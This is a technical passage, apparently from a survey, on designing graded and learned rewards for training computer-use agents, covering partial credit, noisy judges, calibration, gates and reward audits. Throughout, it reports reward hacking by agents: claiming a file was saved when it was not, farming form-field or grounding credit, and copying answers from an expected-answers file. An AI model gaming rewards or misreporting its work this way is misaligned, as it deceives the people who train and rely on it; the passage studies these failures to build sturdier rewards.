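Partial credit can also make it rational to stop early. In the expense task, a workbook without the chart scores 0.85. Suppose that the agent succeeds in adding the chart with probability $q$, but a failed try damages the workbook and lowers its score to 0.40. Trying earns more on average only if

$$q + 0.40\,(1 - q) > 0.85, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > 0.75$$

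With a pass-or-fail reward, stopping earns 0, so any chance of success makes the try worthwhile. In general, if stopping earns $b$ and a failed try leaves a score of $\ell$, the agent should continue only when

$$q > \frac{b - \ell}{1 - \ell}$$

If a failed try leaves the earlier work intact, then $\ell = b$ and continuing has a higher expected score than stopping whenever success is possible. Many desktop tasks work this way, because saved work stays on disk even if the agent runs out of steps. The danger is greatest when the last step can overwrite or corrupt the earlier work.

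Even when finishing is safe, training may encourage it only weakly. Suppose that seven attempts stop at 0.85 and one reaches 1. Without division by the standard deviation, the complete attempt has an advantage of 0.13, compared with 0.88 under a pass-or-fail reward. Dividing would raise both advantages to 2.65. Leaving out the division keeps trivial score differences from having a large effect on training, but it weakens the incentive to complete the last part of a task.

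Verma warns of a related problem with web forms. If an agent earns a reward each time it fills in a field, it can keep filling in fields and never submit the form. The reward should instead depend on whether the field contains the right value. A verifier that reads the form once at the end counts each field only once, so repeating the action earns nothing more. The agent could still complete the form and not submit it.

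### Weighting one task in two ways

These failures suggest what a graded verifier has to satisfy:

- The untouched starting state scores 0, and only a complete result scores 1.
- Each condition checks something the user needs, such as a correct value, and not just that a file, chart or formula exists.
- No achievement earns credit twice.
- A result closer to completion never scores lower than one further away, and damage never raises the score.
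- The step from the best incomplete result to a complete one is large enough to justify the risk of trying.

The CUA-Gym task with employee numbers shows how much the weights matter. The agent must enter five formulas, each padding one employee's number with zeros. The published script gives 0.40 for the first formula, 0.30 for using the right function and format in the other four, and 0.30 for referring to the right cells. Each 0.30 is divided equally among the formulas it covers.

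An alternative would give 0.08 for each fully correct formula and another 0.60 if all five are correct. It would return 0 if the agent changed any of the original numbers.

| Result | Published weights | Alternative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched file | 0 | 0 |
| First formula correct, others missing | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| First three correct, others missing | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| All five formulas show the first employee's number | 0.76 | 0.08 |
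| All five correct, original numbers overwritten | 1 | 0 |
| Everything correct | 1 | 1 |

The published weights put the third and fourth results in the wrong order. An agent that gives all five employees the number 00042 scores higher than one that gets three right and leaves two blank. Training on a group with both results would favour the more harmful one. The alternative weights reverse this order and still give different scores for completing one formula and completing three.

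The alternative weights also make it more worthwhile to finish. After four correct formulas, the published score is about 0.87. If a failed attempt at the fifth would ruin the file and reduce the score to 0, the agent should continue only if it has at least an 87% chance of success. With the alternative weights, the score after four formulas is 0.32, so a 32% chance is enough.

The alternative has the same form as Ma and colleagues' score, and its weights still have to be chosen by judgment. A larger completion bonus makes stopping early less attractive, but it also shrinks the score differences between failed attempts, which are the reason for using graded scores.

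Verma recommends testing reward code on handmade examples of good, bad and nearly correct results before training. The nearly correct examples are the most useful here. CUA-Gym's own tests cover only the first and last rows of the table, where the two sets of weights agree.

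## Continuous scores from a learned model

Unlike a verifier, a judge can give different scores to identical results. In the test by Shi and colleagues, Scale AI's judge gave three identical copies of a document scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175.

Suppose three attempts in a GRPO group had produced those copies. The mean score is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.074. The table shows the resulting advantages and what happens if the software instead uses a pass mark of 0.5, giving a reward of 1 for scores at or above it and 0 for the rest.

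| Copy | Judge's score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Reward with pass mark | Advantage with pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | −0.100 | −1.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.125 | +0.025 | +0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.175 | +0.075 | +1.02 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the raw scores makes the actions behind the third copy more likely and those behind the first less likely, although the outputs are the same. With the pass mark, the group correctly provides no signal.

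Each copy is equally likely to get the highest raw score, so the mistaken updates tend to cancel over many groups instead of pushing the policy in a consistent direction. They still add noise, and dividing by the standard deviation amplifies it.

The noise matters less when one attempt is clearly better than the others. If a fourth attempt scores 0.9, its advantage is 1.70, and those of the three copies become −0.85, −0.50 and −0.35. The gap between the first and third copies shrinks from 2.38 to 0.50. A judge's noise therefore does the most harm when all the attempts are about equally good. This is the case in many groups where every attempt fails, which graded scores are supposed to make useful.

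### What a pass mark costs

A pass mark gives the same reward to all attempts that score on the same side of it. For example, an attempt that never found the right file and scored 0.05 gets the same reward as one that left a single cell wrong and scored 0.45. If the judge's scores reliably reflect such differences, the pass mark discards information that could help the agent learn.

It also makes rewards unstable for outputs that score near the mark. The three scores above suggest that repeated scores of one output have a standard deviation of about 0.09, though three scores give only a rough estimate. If repeated scores follow a bell curve with that spread, a pass mark of 0.5 would have these effects:

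| Average score of the output | Chance of passing | Chance that eight identical outputs get mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0.4 | 13% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 87% | 68% |
| 0.9 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

The pass mark worked for Scale AI's three copies because they all scored far below it. The same judge first gave the perfect financial memo 0.5, which would have put it exactly at the pass mark.

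### A calibrated score is the expected reward

Scale AI's scores measure how well an output meets a rubric. The argument for continuous rewards is stronger when the score is a probability of success. Let $S$ be 1 if an attempt truly succeeded and 0 otherwise, and let $x$ be the evidence that the judge reads. A calibrated judge that makes full use of this evidence reports

$$c(x) = P(S = 1 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}[S \mid x]$$

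This score is the average true reward of all attempts with the same evidence. Its average over many attempts equals the true success rate, so it is unbiased.

It also varies less than a verdict. Suppose the judge instead returned a verdict $V$, drawn at random so that it is 1 with probability $c$. Both rewards have the same average, but the variance of the verdict is

$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathbb{E}[c(1-c)]$$

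The last term is noise from drawing the verdict at random, which a continuous score avoids. If the evidence supports a 70% chance of success for each of eight attempts, a calibrated judge scores them all 0.7 and training makes no update. If each verdict were instead drawn at random with a 70% chance of a pass, 94% of such groups would contain both passes and failures, and training would act on differences that came only from the draw.

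A pass mark also removes the random draw, but it introduces a bias. Suppose method A always leaves evidence that supports a 55% chance of success, while method B leaves clear evidence of success 60% of the time and clear evidence of failure 40% of the time. Calibrated scores average 0.55 for A and 0.60 for B, which correctly favours B. With a pass mark of 0.5, A gets a reward of 1 every time and B still averages 0.60, so training favours the worse method.

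Software can compute a continuous score from the probabilities a judge assigns to its possible verdicts, instead of having the judge write a number. *GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge whose verdict is one of two tokens and used their probabilities to rank possible actions while the agent was working. Using probabilities removes the randomness of sampling the verdict, but if the judge writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning can still vary between runs.

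### Where the calibration argument fails

A judge may be badly calibrated. Suppose it is right about clear successes and failures but reports 0.8 when the evidence supports only 0.55. Method A then averages 0.8 and method B averages 0.6, so the continuous score also ranks the wrong method higher.

A judge can also be calibrated without being useful. If an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts, a judge that gives every attempt 0.3 is calibrated, but the agent can't learn anything from its scores.

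Hidden state causes a less obvious failure. In the earlier workbook example, 10 of 100 attempts entered the right total and saved the workbook, and another 20 entered it without saving. A judge that reads only the last screenshot can't distinguish these 30 attempts, so if it is calibrated, it gives each one a score of one third.

The 30 scores add up to 10, the true number of successes, so the average is right. But saved and unsaved attempts all get 0.33, when they should get 1 and 0 respectively, so training on these scores doesn't teach the agent to save.

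The score needs to equal the chance of success given everything the agent did, because training changes the probability of those actions. If $\tau$ is the trajectory and $g(\tau)$ is the direction in which rewarding it would change the model's weights, then

$$\mathbb{E}[S\,g(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\big[P(S=1 \mid \tau)\,g(\tau)\big]$$

A calibrated score can replace the true reward without bias if it equals $P(S=1 \mid \tau)$, the probability of success given the trajectory. Hidden state adds no bias if it depends only on chance. For example, if a server silently loses half of all changes regardless of what the agent does, 0.5 is an unbiased reward for making the change correctly. A score based only on the last screenshot does not meet this condition, because the screenshot leaves out something the agent controls.

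Training can then make the judge miscalibrated. Its score of 0.33 is correct only while one in three of these attempts saves the file. If the more common attempts that don't save the file displace those that do, the true success rate will fall towards zero while the judge still gives 0.33. This would be reward overoptimisation, even though the judge was calibrated at the start.

Developers can test calibration by labelling a sample of attempts as successes or failures. If the scores are calibrated, about 80% of the attempts scored near 0.8 should have succeeded. Developers would have to check each common way of ending a task separately and repeat the test as the agent changes. Even with 100 labelled attempts of one kind scored near 0.8, the measured success rate would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

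### Averaging repeated scores

Averaging several independent scores of the same attempt reduces random variation. Suppose the true scores of the attempts in a group have a standard deviation of 0.09, and repeated scores of one attempt vary by the same amount. Noise then accounts for 50% of the variance in single scores, 20% in averages of four, and 6% in averages of sixteen. Scoring each attempt sixteen times requires 128 judgments for a group of eight.

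Averaging several scores for each output doesn't help when the outputs are identical and training divides by the standard deviation. The averages are closer together than single scores, but the division scales the remaining differences back up.

Shared bias, such as the credit Scale AI's judge gave for charts it never received, also remains after averaging. Subtracting the group's mean removes the error if the judge overrates every attempt in a group by the same amount, but if it overrates only the attempts that claim success, training rewards the agent for claiming success.

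### Scoring single actions

Learned process rewards have improved agents in several experiments, though many of these rewards are pass or fail at each step. They are graded only in the sense that one attempt receives many verdicts. *PRO-CUA* trains web agents in this way, repeating four steps ten times:

1. The current agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites, and the software records the situations it reaches.
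2. For each recorded situation, the agent proposes several actions without carrying them out.
3. A judge reads the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot with the proposed target marked in red. It predicts what the action would do and returns 1 or 0.
4. GRPO compares the proposals for the same situation.

The main baseline also uses GRPO on single actions, but its reward comes from fixed rules that compare each proposal with the action the agent took in a successful attempt. These are the success rates in percent for a 4-billion-parameter model:

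| Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| Imitation of successful attempts | 29.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| Rule-based rewards for actions | 34.7 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| PRO-CUA | 42.4 | 34.7 | 28.8 |

The learned reward did better on two benchmarks and slightly worse on the third. An 8-billion-parameter model did better with the learned reward on all three, by 2.0 to 9.4 percentage points.

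Most of the gain on WebVoyager seems to come from more training data, because the judge, unlike the rules, can also score actions in situations from failed attempts. When both methods used only situations from successful attempts, the judge's advantage was about 2 points (36.6% or 36.8%, depending on the judge, against 34.7%). The full method gained almost 6 points more. Both rewards score each action separately, so the 2-point difference reflects the source of the reward, not how often it is given. GPT-5 decided which of the final attempts succeeded, so all these results also depend on a judge.

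As judges, GPT-5-mini approved about half of the proposals and Qwen3-VL-4B approved more than 70%, yet the resulting agents performed almost equally well. *PRO-CUA* concludes that this kind of training doesn't need perfectly calibrated rewards, because GRPO compares proposals within a group. That is reasonable if a judge is equally strict or lenient with every proposal, but not if it favors one kind of action over another, because that bias remains after GRPO subtracts the group mean.

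GUI-Shepherd provides a clearer comparison between a learned judge and correct outcome rewards. Chen and colleagues trained the judge on 52,000 phone interactions that people had labelled as right or wrong, with explanations written by GPT-4o. The judge then rewarded every step while an agent trained with PPO. The comparison agents received one reward at the end of each attempt, from the benchmark's own program. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, so the number solved can be calculated from the published percentages.

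| Training | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 38 |
| PPO with the program's outcome reward | 37.0% | 43 |
| A GRPO-based method with the program's outcome reward | 37.0% | 43 |
| PPO with the judge's reward at every step | 40.5% | 47 |

The agent that learned from the judge did best, even though the comparison agents learned from the same program that measured success. So better judgment of final results can't explain its lead. Feedback at every step may have helped, and so may the human labels, half of which came from AndroidWorld's own environment. Chen and colleagues also used the judge's weights to initialise PPO's reward-predicting model.

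They tested the effect of label quality by training three versions of the judge and using each to choose among an agent's proposed actions, without training the agent further. The agent's success rate was 33.6% with labels from GPT-4o, which were 86% accurate, and 34.4% when a better prompt raised label accuracy to 92%. With human labels, which were 98% accurate, it was 36.2%. The comparison isolates the effect of better judging, but the difference between the worst and best labels is only about three tasks.

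A separate test on recorded phone tasks compared training an agent with rewards based on the correct actions and training it with the judge's rewards. The judge's rewards produced about 85% as much improvement in choosing the right type of action, but took 375 training steps instead of 200.

### Keeping the judge up to date

*Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* (ICML 2026) trains the agent and the judge in turn to keep the judge accurate as the agent changes. The judge learns from pairs of actions in the same situation, one from a trusted demonstration and one that the current agent proposes, so its training data includes the agent's newest mistakes. A good alternative to the demonstrated action may also be treated as the worse of the two, much as it is under rules that match demonstrations.

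The method turns the judge's scores for individual steps into one reward by taking the lowest score, or a smoother version of it. If four steps score 0.90, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.90, their mean is 0.74 but their minimum is 0.20. Using the minimum suits tasks in which a single mistake, such as stopping before saving, ruins the result, because an agent can't make up for the mistake by adding harmless steps.

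But taking the minimum makes the reward more sensitive to noise. If every step deserves 0.80 and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.09, the lowest score averages about 0.66 in a 10-step attempt and 0.62 in a 30-step attempt. The longer attempt gets less reward on average, even though its steps are no worse.

The paper reports the best precision to date on AgentRewardBench, a test of judges. The 7-billion-parameter agent was competitive on ScreenSpot-V2, ScreenSpot-Pro and Mind2Web. These benchmarks mostly test whether an agent can find the right element or choose the next action, so they give only indirect evidence of whether it can complete whole tasks. The agent's results also don't separate the effect of graded scores from the effect of a better judge.

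### Credit for milestones

The value of a click can depend on what the agent does next, so some methods also score longer stretches of an attempt. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* scores both individual actions and groups of related actions, then combines the scores. Other methods reward the agent for reaching milestones.

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) derives its milestones from the agent's own successes. When the benchmark's program confirms that an attempt succeeded, GPT-4o summarises the attempt as a list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked", and revises the list when the agent finds a better route. A small language model then compares a description of each action with the next milestone. If their similarity exceeds 0.75, the milestone counts as reached.

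The program still decides whether each attempt succeeded. In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone earn extra reward. In a failed attempt, every step receives

$$\frac{k}{K} + \begin{cases} 0.5\,s_t & \text{if step } t \text{ reaches a milestone} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $k$ of the $K$ milestones were reached and $s_t$ is the similarity score. The milestone reward has an initial weight of 0.3, which shrinks slightly after each round of training.

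The researchers compared this method with the program's outcome reward alone and with GPT-4o scores for every step. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Reward | AndroidWorld, 7B model | MobileMiniWob++, 7B model | AndroidWorld, 3B model | MobileMiniWob++, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.8 | 57.6 | 18.1 | 52.1 |
| Outcome only | 39.7 | 51.1 | 26.7 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o score for each step | 36.2 | 58.8 | 27.5 | 54.3 |
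| Milestones | 44.0 | 61.1 | 31.0 | 57.6 |

The milestone reward did best in every column. GPT-4o's scores for single steps did better than the outcome reward in two columns and worse in the other two, so frequent feedback doesn't help reliably by itself. On AndroidWorld's 21 hard tasks, the 7B model solved three before training, two after training on outcomes, three with GPT-4o's scores and four with milestones. These numbers are too small to show much about hard tasks.

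The same program decided success for both the outcome-only and milestone agents, so the milestone agent's lead can't come from better judgment of outcomes. Removing the $k/K$ credit from failed attempts also reduced performance more than any other change to the reward. This is fairly direct evidence that partial credit helped. However, the milestones also add GPT-4o's account of which steps mattered, information that the outcome reward lacks.

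The method can't help with a task the agent has never completed, because it needs one success to generate milestones. Its matching is also imperfect. On 500 human-labelled pairs of actions and milestones, the small model was right 81.3% of the time and GPT-4o 85.4%. The small model took 11 seconds and GPT-4o about 780. Since matching relies on a description of the action rather than the resulting screen, a click that missed its button might still earn credit. Zheng and colleagues limit such errors by requiring the agent to reach the milestones in order.

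### How well judges measure progress

A milestone reward needs a reliable way to detect which milestones the agent has reached. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, tested judges on this using 305 long desktop tasks, with an average of 9.2 subgoals each that the agent has to complete in order. People spent more than 5,000 hours labelling the steps of recorded attempts. For each step, they noted which subgoal it targeted, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

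The table compares two OpenAI models with an independent human reviewer. The scores are macro-F1, which averages F1 over the "yes" and "no" answers so that the rarer answer counts as much as the more common one.

| Question about a step | GPT-5.6-Sol | GPT-5.6-Luna | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 97.0 | 97.7 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 58.9 | 91.6 |
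| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 52.8 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 93.3 | 97.6 |

Both models are good at recognising a completed subgoal but much worse at recognising progress towards one. Over a whole attempt, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly determined the final status of 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for the reviewer. Its estimate of the share completed was off by an average of 7 percentage points, less than one subgoal in a typical task. These results favour rewards that count completed subgoals over rewards for any step that seems to make progress. Whether a step makes progress is also sometimes debatable, such as when it adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug.

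People marked the subgoal as impossible in 15.3% of cases, but GPT-5.6-Sol did so in only 9.7% when it answered without reasoning and 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting. Averaging repeated answers would not remove this bias towards judging subgoals possible. In training, the bias could penalise an agent for correctly giving up.

Cost is another limit. Judging all 305 attempts cost about $250 with GPT-5.6-Sol and $15 with Luna. At those prices, judging 100,000 training attempts would cost about $82,000 with Sol or $5,000 with Luna. Wang and colleagues measure how accurate the scores are but leave their use as training rewards to future work, so they do not test whether agents learn from them.

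### Separating grading from better judging

None of the experiments above isolates the effect of continuous scores, which would require training one agent on a judge's scores and another on pass-or-fail verdicts derived from the same scores. *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification* compared agents that differed only in the source of their reward, but every source gave pass-or-fail verdicts, so the comparison measured the quality of the judges and not the effect of continuous scores.

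*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compared graded and pass-or-fail rewards, using a program that checks mathematical proofs about software. One model earned credit for each condition it proved, and the other earned 1 only if the whole proof passed. Both trained with the same settings for the same number of steps. The benefit of graded rewards depended on the task. When the models had to write code, 93.5% of the results passed with graded rewards and 71.0% with pass-or-fail rewards. When they had to repair annotations, the figures were 76.7% and 75.2%. The scores came from fixed rules, so the study doesn't show whether the gain would remain if a noisy, biased judge assigned them.

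Confirming small gains also requires repeated training runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to click the "Remote" filter on a copy of a job site. In five training runs that differed only in random seed, the agent learned to click the filter in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the test situations. The researchers estimate that with this much variation, a single-run improvement of the size usually published would point in the wrong direction about a third of the time. Their training method partly imitates corrections from a judge, so other methods may vary less. Even so, GUI-Shepherd's lead of four tasks and PRO-CUA's 2-point advantage over rules are small enough that a repeat could reverse them.

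## Combining verified outcomes with learned scores

A judge can rank failed attempts that a pass-or-fail verifier scores the same, but it may rank a failure above a success. Hu and colleagues report that developers of screen agents are moving towards rewards that combine several sources.

The simplest combination adds the two. If $V$ is the verifier's verdict (1 or 0) and $g$ is the judge's score, between 0 and 1, the reward is

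$$R = V + \lambda g$$

A failed attempt receives a reward of at most $\lambda$, and a successful one receives at least 1. If $\lambda$ is below 1, every success receives a higher reward than any failure. If $\lambda$ is above 1, or the learned score has no upper limit, a failure can receive a higher reward than a success.

### A sum that collapsed

Verma trained a search agent with a reward that summed five parts. The agent earned reward for the F1 overlap between its answer and the reference, and for grounding, which means using text it had retrieved. It lost reward for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed commands. The agent could collect the grounding reward and avoid the penalties without answering correctly. Fixed rules computed all five parts, so this weakness did not come from a judge.

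Verma attributes the fall in exact matches described earlier, from 26.8% to 19.9%, to this sum rather than to F1 alone. The fall happened between steps 500 and 1,000, and training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that a length limit was cutting off answers and doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

### Gates

Verma's solution was to multiply the other four parts by a factor that depends on correctness. If $F$ is the F1 score and $a$ is the grounding reward minus the penalties, the new reward is

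$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,a, \qquad \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}$$

The factor $F\,\sigma(F)$ is 0 when the answer shares no words with the reference, 0.31 when $F$ is 0.5, and 0.73 when $F$ is 1. A completely wrong answer therefore receives no credit for good grounding, but a half-matching wrong answer, such as "Pierre Curie" for "Marie Curie", receives almost a third of the extra credit. The factor also cancels the penalties for completely wrong answers, so one produced after 20 pointless searches scores the same as one produced after a single search.

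Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking. In a later experiment without the gate, the agent got worse but training did not collapse, so the missing gate can't fully explain the original collapse. The later runs also used a method for controlling exploration, which may have helped prevent another collapse.

Shi and colleagues recommend a stricter version for office tasks, a hard gate. This is a condition that must hold before any graded credit counts:

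$$R = K \sum_i w_i c_i$$

Here $K$ is 1 if the core facts are right and 0 otherwise, and the sum is the usual weighted score for individual items, each of which a program or a judge can grade. In the earlier test with falsified documents, 13 verifiers made only small deductions, and a hard gate on the key number would have reduced their scores to 0.

The other 25 verifiers missed the change, and a gate built from the same checks would have missed it too. A gate can also pass work that the agent never did. In one of Scale AI's tasks, the agent opened the file with the expected answers and copied them into two financial risk reports, which passed. A gate also makes false negatives more harmful, because a correct document that fails it loses all its graded credit. Shi and colleagues did not test how training with such a gate affects an agent's learning.

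### Separate bands for passes and failures

Instead of removing graded credit from failures, a reward can keep it within a narrow range. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, do this with a method called HERO, which they tested on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker compares each answer with the reference, and a reward model scores the whole solution. HERO then rescales the scores separately for the answers that failed and those that passed:

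$$R = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{g - g_{\min}}{g_{\max} - g_{\min}} & \text{if } V = 0 \\[2ex] 1-\beta + 2\beta\,\dfrac{g - g_{\min}}{g_{\max} - g_{\min}} & \text{if } V = 1 \end{cases}$$

The minimum and maximum come from the answers in the same group that received the same verdict, and a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Tao and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.05 for problems with easily checked answers and to 0.1 for the rest. With 0.1, failures score between −0.1 and 0.1 and passes between 0.9 and 1.1, so a failure always scores below a pass, whatever its reward-model score.

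That protection matters because the reward model was unsafe to use alone. On problems with hard-to-check answers, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 training steps. But accuracy on a separate test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then almost to zero.

The main results are for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. The figures are average accuracy in percent. GPT-4o graded the tests whose answers are hard to check.

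| Reward | Four easily checked tests | Two hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Verifier only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

Weighted sums of the two rewards did worse than HERO. With the verifier's weight at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the models scored 57.6%, 58.7% and 55.9% on the easily checked tests. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Without that extra weighting it scored 60.8%, so the bands alone beat the best sum by about 2 points. (The weighting has an effect only if training doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, since the division would cancel it.)

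Most of the benefit came from grading failures. A version that graded only the rejected answers still scored 61.4%. Some of those answers may have been correct, because rule-based checkers often reject unusual formats. When the training problems had hard-to-check answers, the verifier-only model scored 47.4%, slightly below the 48.2% it started from. HERO reached 56.8% and the reward model alone reached 55.1%, so the reward model seems to have made up for a poor verifier here. But HERO can only partly correct a false negative, because a rejected answer stays in the lower band even if it is right.

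All of HERO's evidence comes from mathematics. The closest example from screen agents is the milestone reward that Zheng and colleagues used on phone tasks, which did better than outcome rewards alone. It also keeps the rewards for passes and failures apart, since at its initial weight it adds at most 0.45 to a step in a failed attempt, while success adds 1.

### Four attempts under three rewards

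Suppose four attempts at the workbook task go as follows. The judge sees only the last screenshot and the agent's closing message.

| Attempt | What happened | Verifier | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct total, file saved, but a menu hides the cell in the last screenshot | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Correct total, file not saved, agent says that it saved | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Sum misses the last month, file saved | 0 | 0.5 |
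| 4 | Lost in the menus until the step limit | 0 | 0.1 |

The next table compares a plain sum with $\lambda = 2$, a gated reward of $V(1 + 2g)$, and HERO's bands with $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$. The advantages are divided by the standard deviation.

| Attempt | Sum | Advantage | Gate | Advantage | Bands | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.72 | 1.6 | 1.73 | 0.9 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.04 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.1 | −0.32 |
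| 3 | 1.0 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.57 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −1.53 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.1 | −0.82 |

Under the plain sum, the unsaved attempt outranks the successful one, so training reinforces the false claim more strongly than the save. The gate prevents this, but it produces the same advantage values as a pass-or-fail reward, because it uses the judge's score only to distinguish between passing attempts and only one attempt passed.

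The bands keep the successful attempt on top and also rank the failures. The ranking is reasonable for attempt 4, which achieved the least. It is less clear that attempt 2 deserves a smaller penalty than attempt 3, because the judge preferred attempt 2 partly because of a false claim, and the bands preserve that preference.

### When every attempt fails

Without attempt 1, the gate gives every remaining attempt 0 and the group provides no reward signal. A gate on core facts is less restrictive than one on complete success. In the earlier example, the agent completed a task in 2% of its attempts, and 85% of groups of eight contained no success. If the same agent gets the core facts right in 20% of its attempts, only about 17% of groups have no attempt that passes the gate. On harder tasks, the agent may not get even the core facts right. Verma warns that the agent then has only zero rewards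 to learn from again, and recommends starting with demonstrations or easier tasks.

Bands still provide a signal when every attempt fails, but it comes entirely from the learned score. If the three identical documents that Scale AI's judge scored 0, 0.125 and 0.175 all failed the verifier, HERO would rescale their scores to −0.10, 0.04 and 0.10. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives advantages of −1.36, 0.34 and 1.02, the same as for the raw scores, so narrowing the band wouldn't help.

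Without the division, the advantages would be −0.11, 0.03 and 0.09, far below the 0.68 that the successful attempt would get in the earlier group. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents with a graded judge, omits the division for this reason. HERO's own rescaling still stretches tiny differences, so scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 would be spread across the whole band. Multiplying every failed attempt's score by a fixed number instead would keep such differences tiny.

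*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested a reward of this kind on 1,758 mathematics problems that the model usually failed. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned $0.5p$, where $p$ is a judge's estimate of the fraction of steps before the first error. Between 42% and 51% of the groups contained only wrong answers, and for these only the judge provided a signal. Yet after 50 training steps, the model scored 75.7% on a separate test, compared with 75.3% when the answer key was the only reward. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −1.3 to 2.1 points.

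Another design gives the learned model no influence at all when the verifier can distinguish the attempts. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use a process reward model only for groups in which every attempt fails. For step $j$ of attempt $i$, the advantage is

$$A_{i,j} = \begin{cases} \hat{A}_i & \text{if some attempts pass and some fail} \\[1ex] \dfrac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)} & \text{if every attempt fails} \end{cases}$$

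Here $\hat{A}_i$ is the ordinary group-relative advantage, $c_{i,j}$ is the sum of the model's scores from step $j$ to the end, and $\bar{c}$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of these sums across the group. This fully preserves the verifier's ranking, but it gives the model's noise full weight in groups where every attempt fails. The sums also favour longer attempts if step scores are positive. If every step scores 0.8, the sum at the first step is 24 for a 30-step failure and 8 for a 10-step failure.

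The results support the gate more clearly than the use of learned scores. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.6% with VeriGate, 39.8% with ordinary GRPO and 34.0% when the process reward model controlled every group. But Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that does not divide by the standard deviation and uses no learned score, scored 44.4%. When the researchers trained only on prompts that still had no correct answer after ordinary GRPO, the verifier reward stayed close to zero with VeriGate too.

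### Auditing a learned reward with verified tasks

Gates and bands need a verifier for every task. If some tasks lack one, developers can use verifiers for only part of the training data, much as UI-TARS-2 uses different rewards for different kinds of task. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how software responds to an agent. A judge scores its predictions from 5 to 25, and for some of the data a verifier also gives 0 or 25. Such checks discourage reward hacking on the verified examples, but the judge can still make mistakes on the rest.

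Verified tasks can also measure those mistakes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training record from a fixed, imperfect reward can't reveal which accepted answers are wrong. Suppose every accepted answer is correct in one world and some are wrong in another. If the reward accepts the same answers in both, training produces the same record, so no method that analyses only this record can tell the two worlds apart. The proof concerns verifiers, but the same reasoning applies to a judge.

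Researchers showed how an incomplete verifier can reward wrong answers by training a small language model to replace digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then fully checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to make the wrong ones less likely. With this correction, 95.2% of the answers were correct. These checks were free of errors, which is hard to achieve on desktop tasks.

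For a computer-use agent, a standing audit could work like this:

1. Set aside a varied collection of tasks with well-tested verifiers.
2. At regular intervals, have the current agent attempt them.
3. Score each attempt with both the verifier and the judge, without using either score for training.
4. Calculate the judge's false positive and false negative rates.
5. Have people inspect a sample of the disagreements, since the verifier may be the one that is wrong.
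6. If either rate passes a limit set before training, stop or retrain the judge.

Overall agreement isn't enough to detect a problem. The table shows two invented audits of 200 attempts each.

| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 150 | 80 |
| Failures the judge credited | 15 | 24 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 30% |
| Successful attempts | 50 | 120 |
| Successes the judge rejected | 10 | 1 |
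| False negative rate | 20% | 0.8% |
| Overall agreement | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The judge agrees with the verifier equally often in both audits, but its false positive rate has tripled. The increase is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The agent may have learned to fool the judge, or it may have stopped making obvious mistakes. Either way, the judge now gives less guidance about the failures that remain. The false positive rate is especially important because Sun and colleagues found that judges of computer-use attempts tend to be too lenient.

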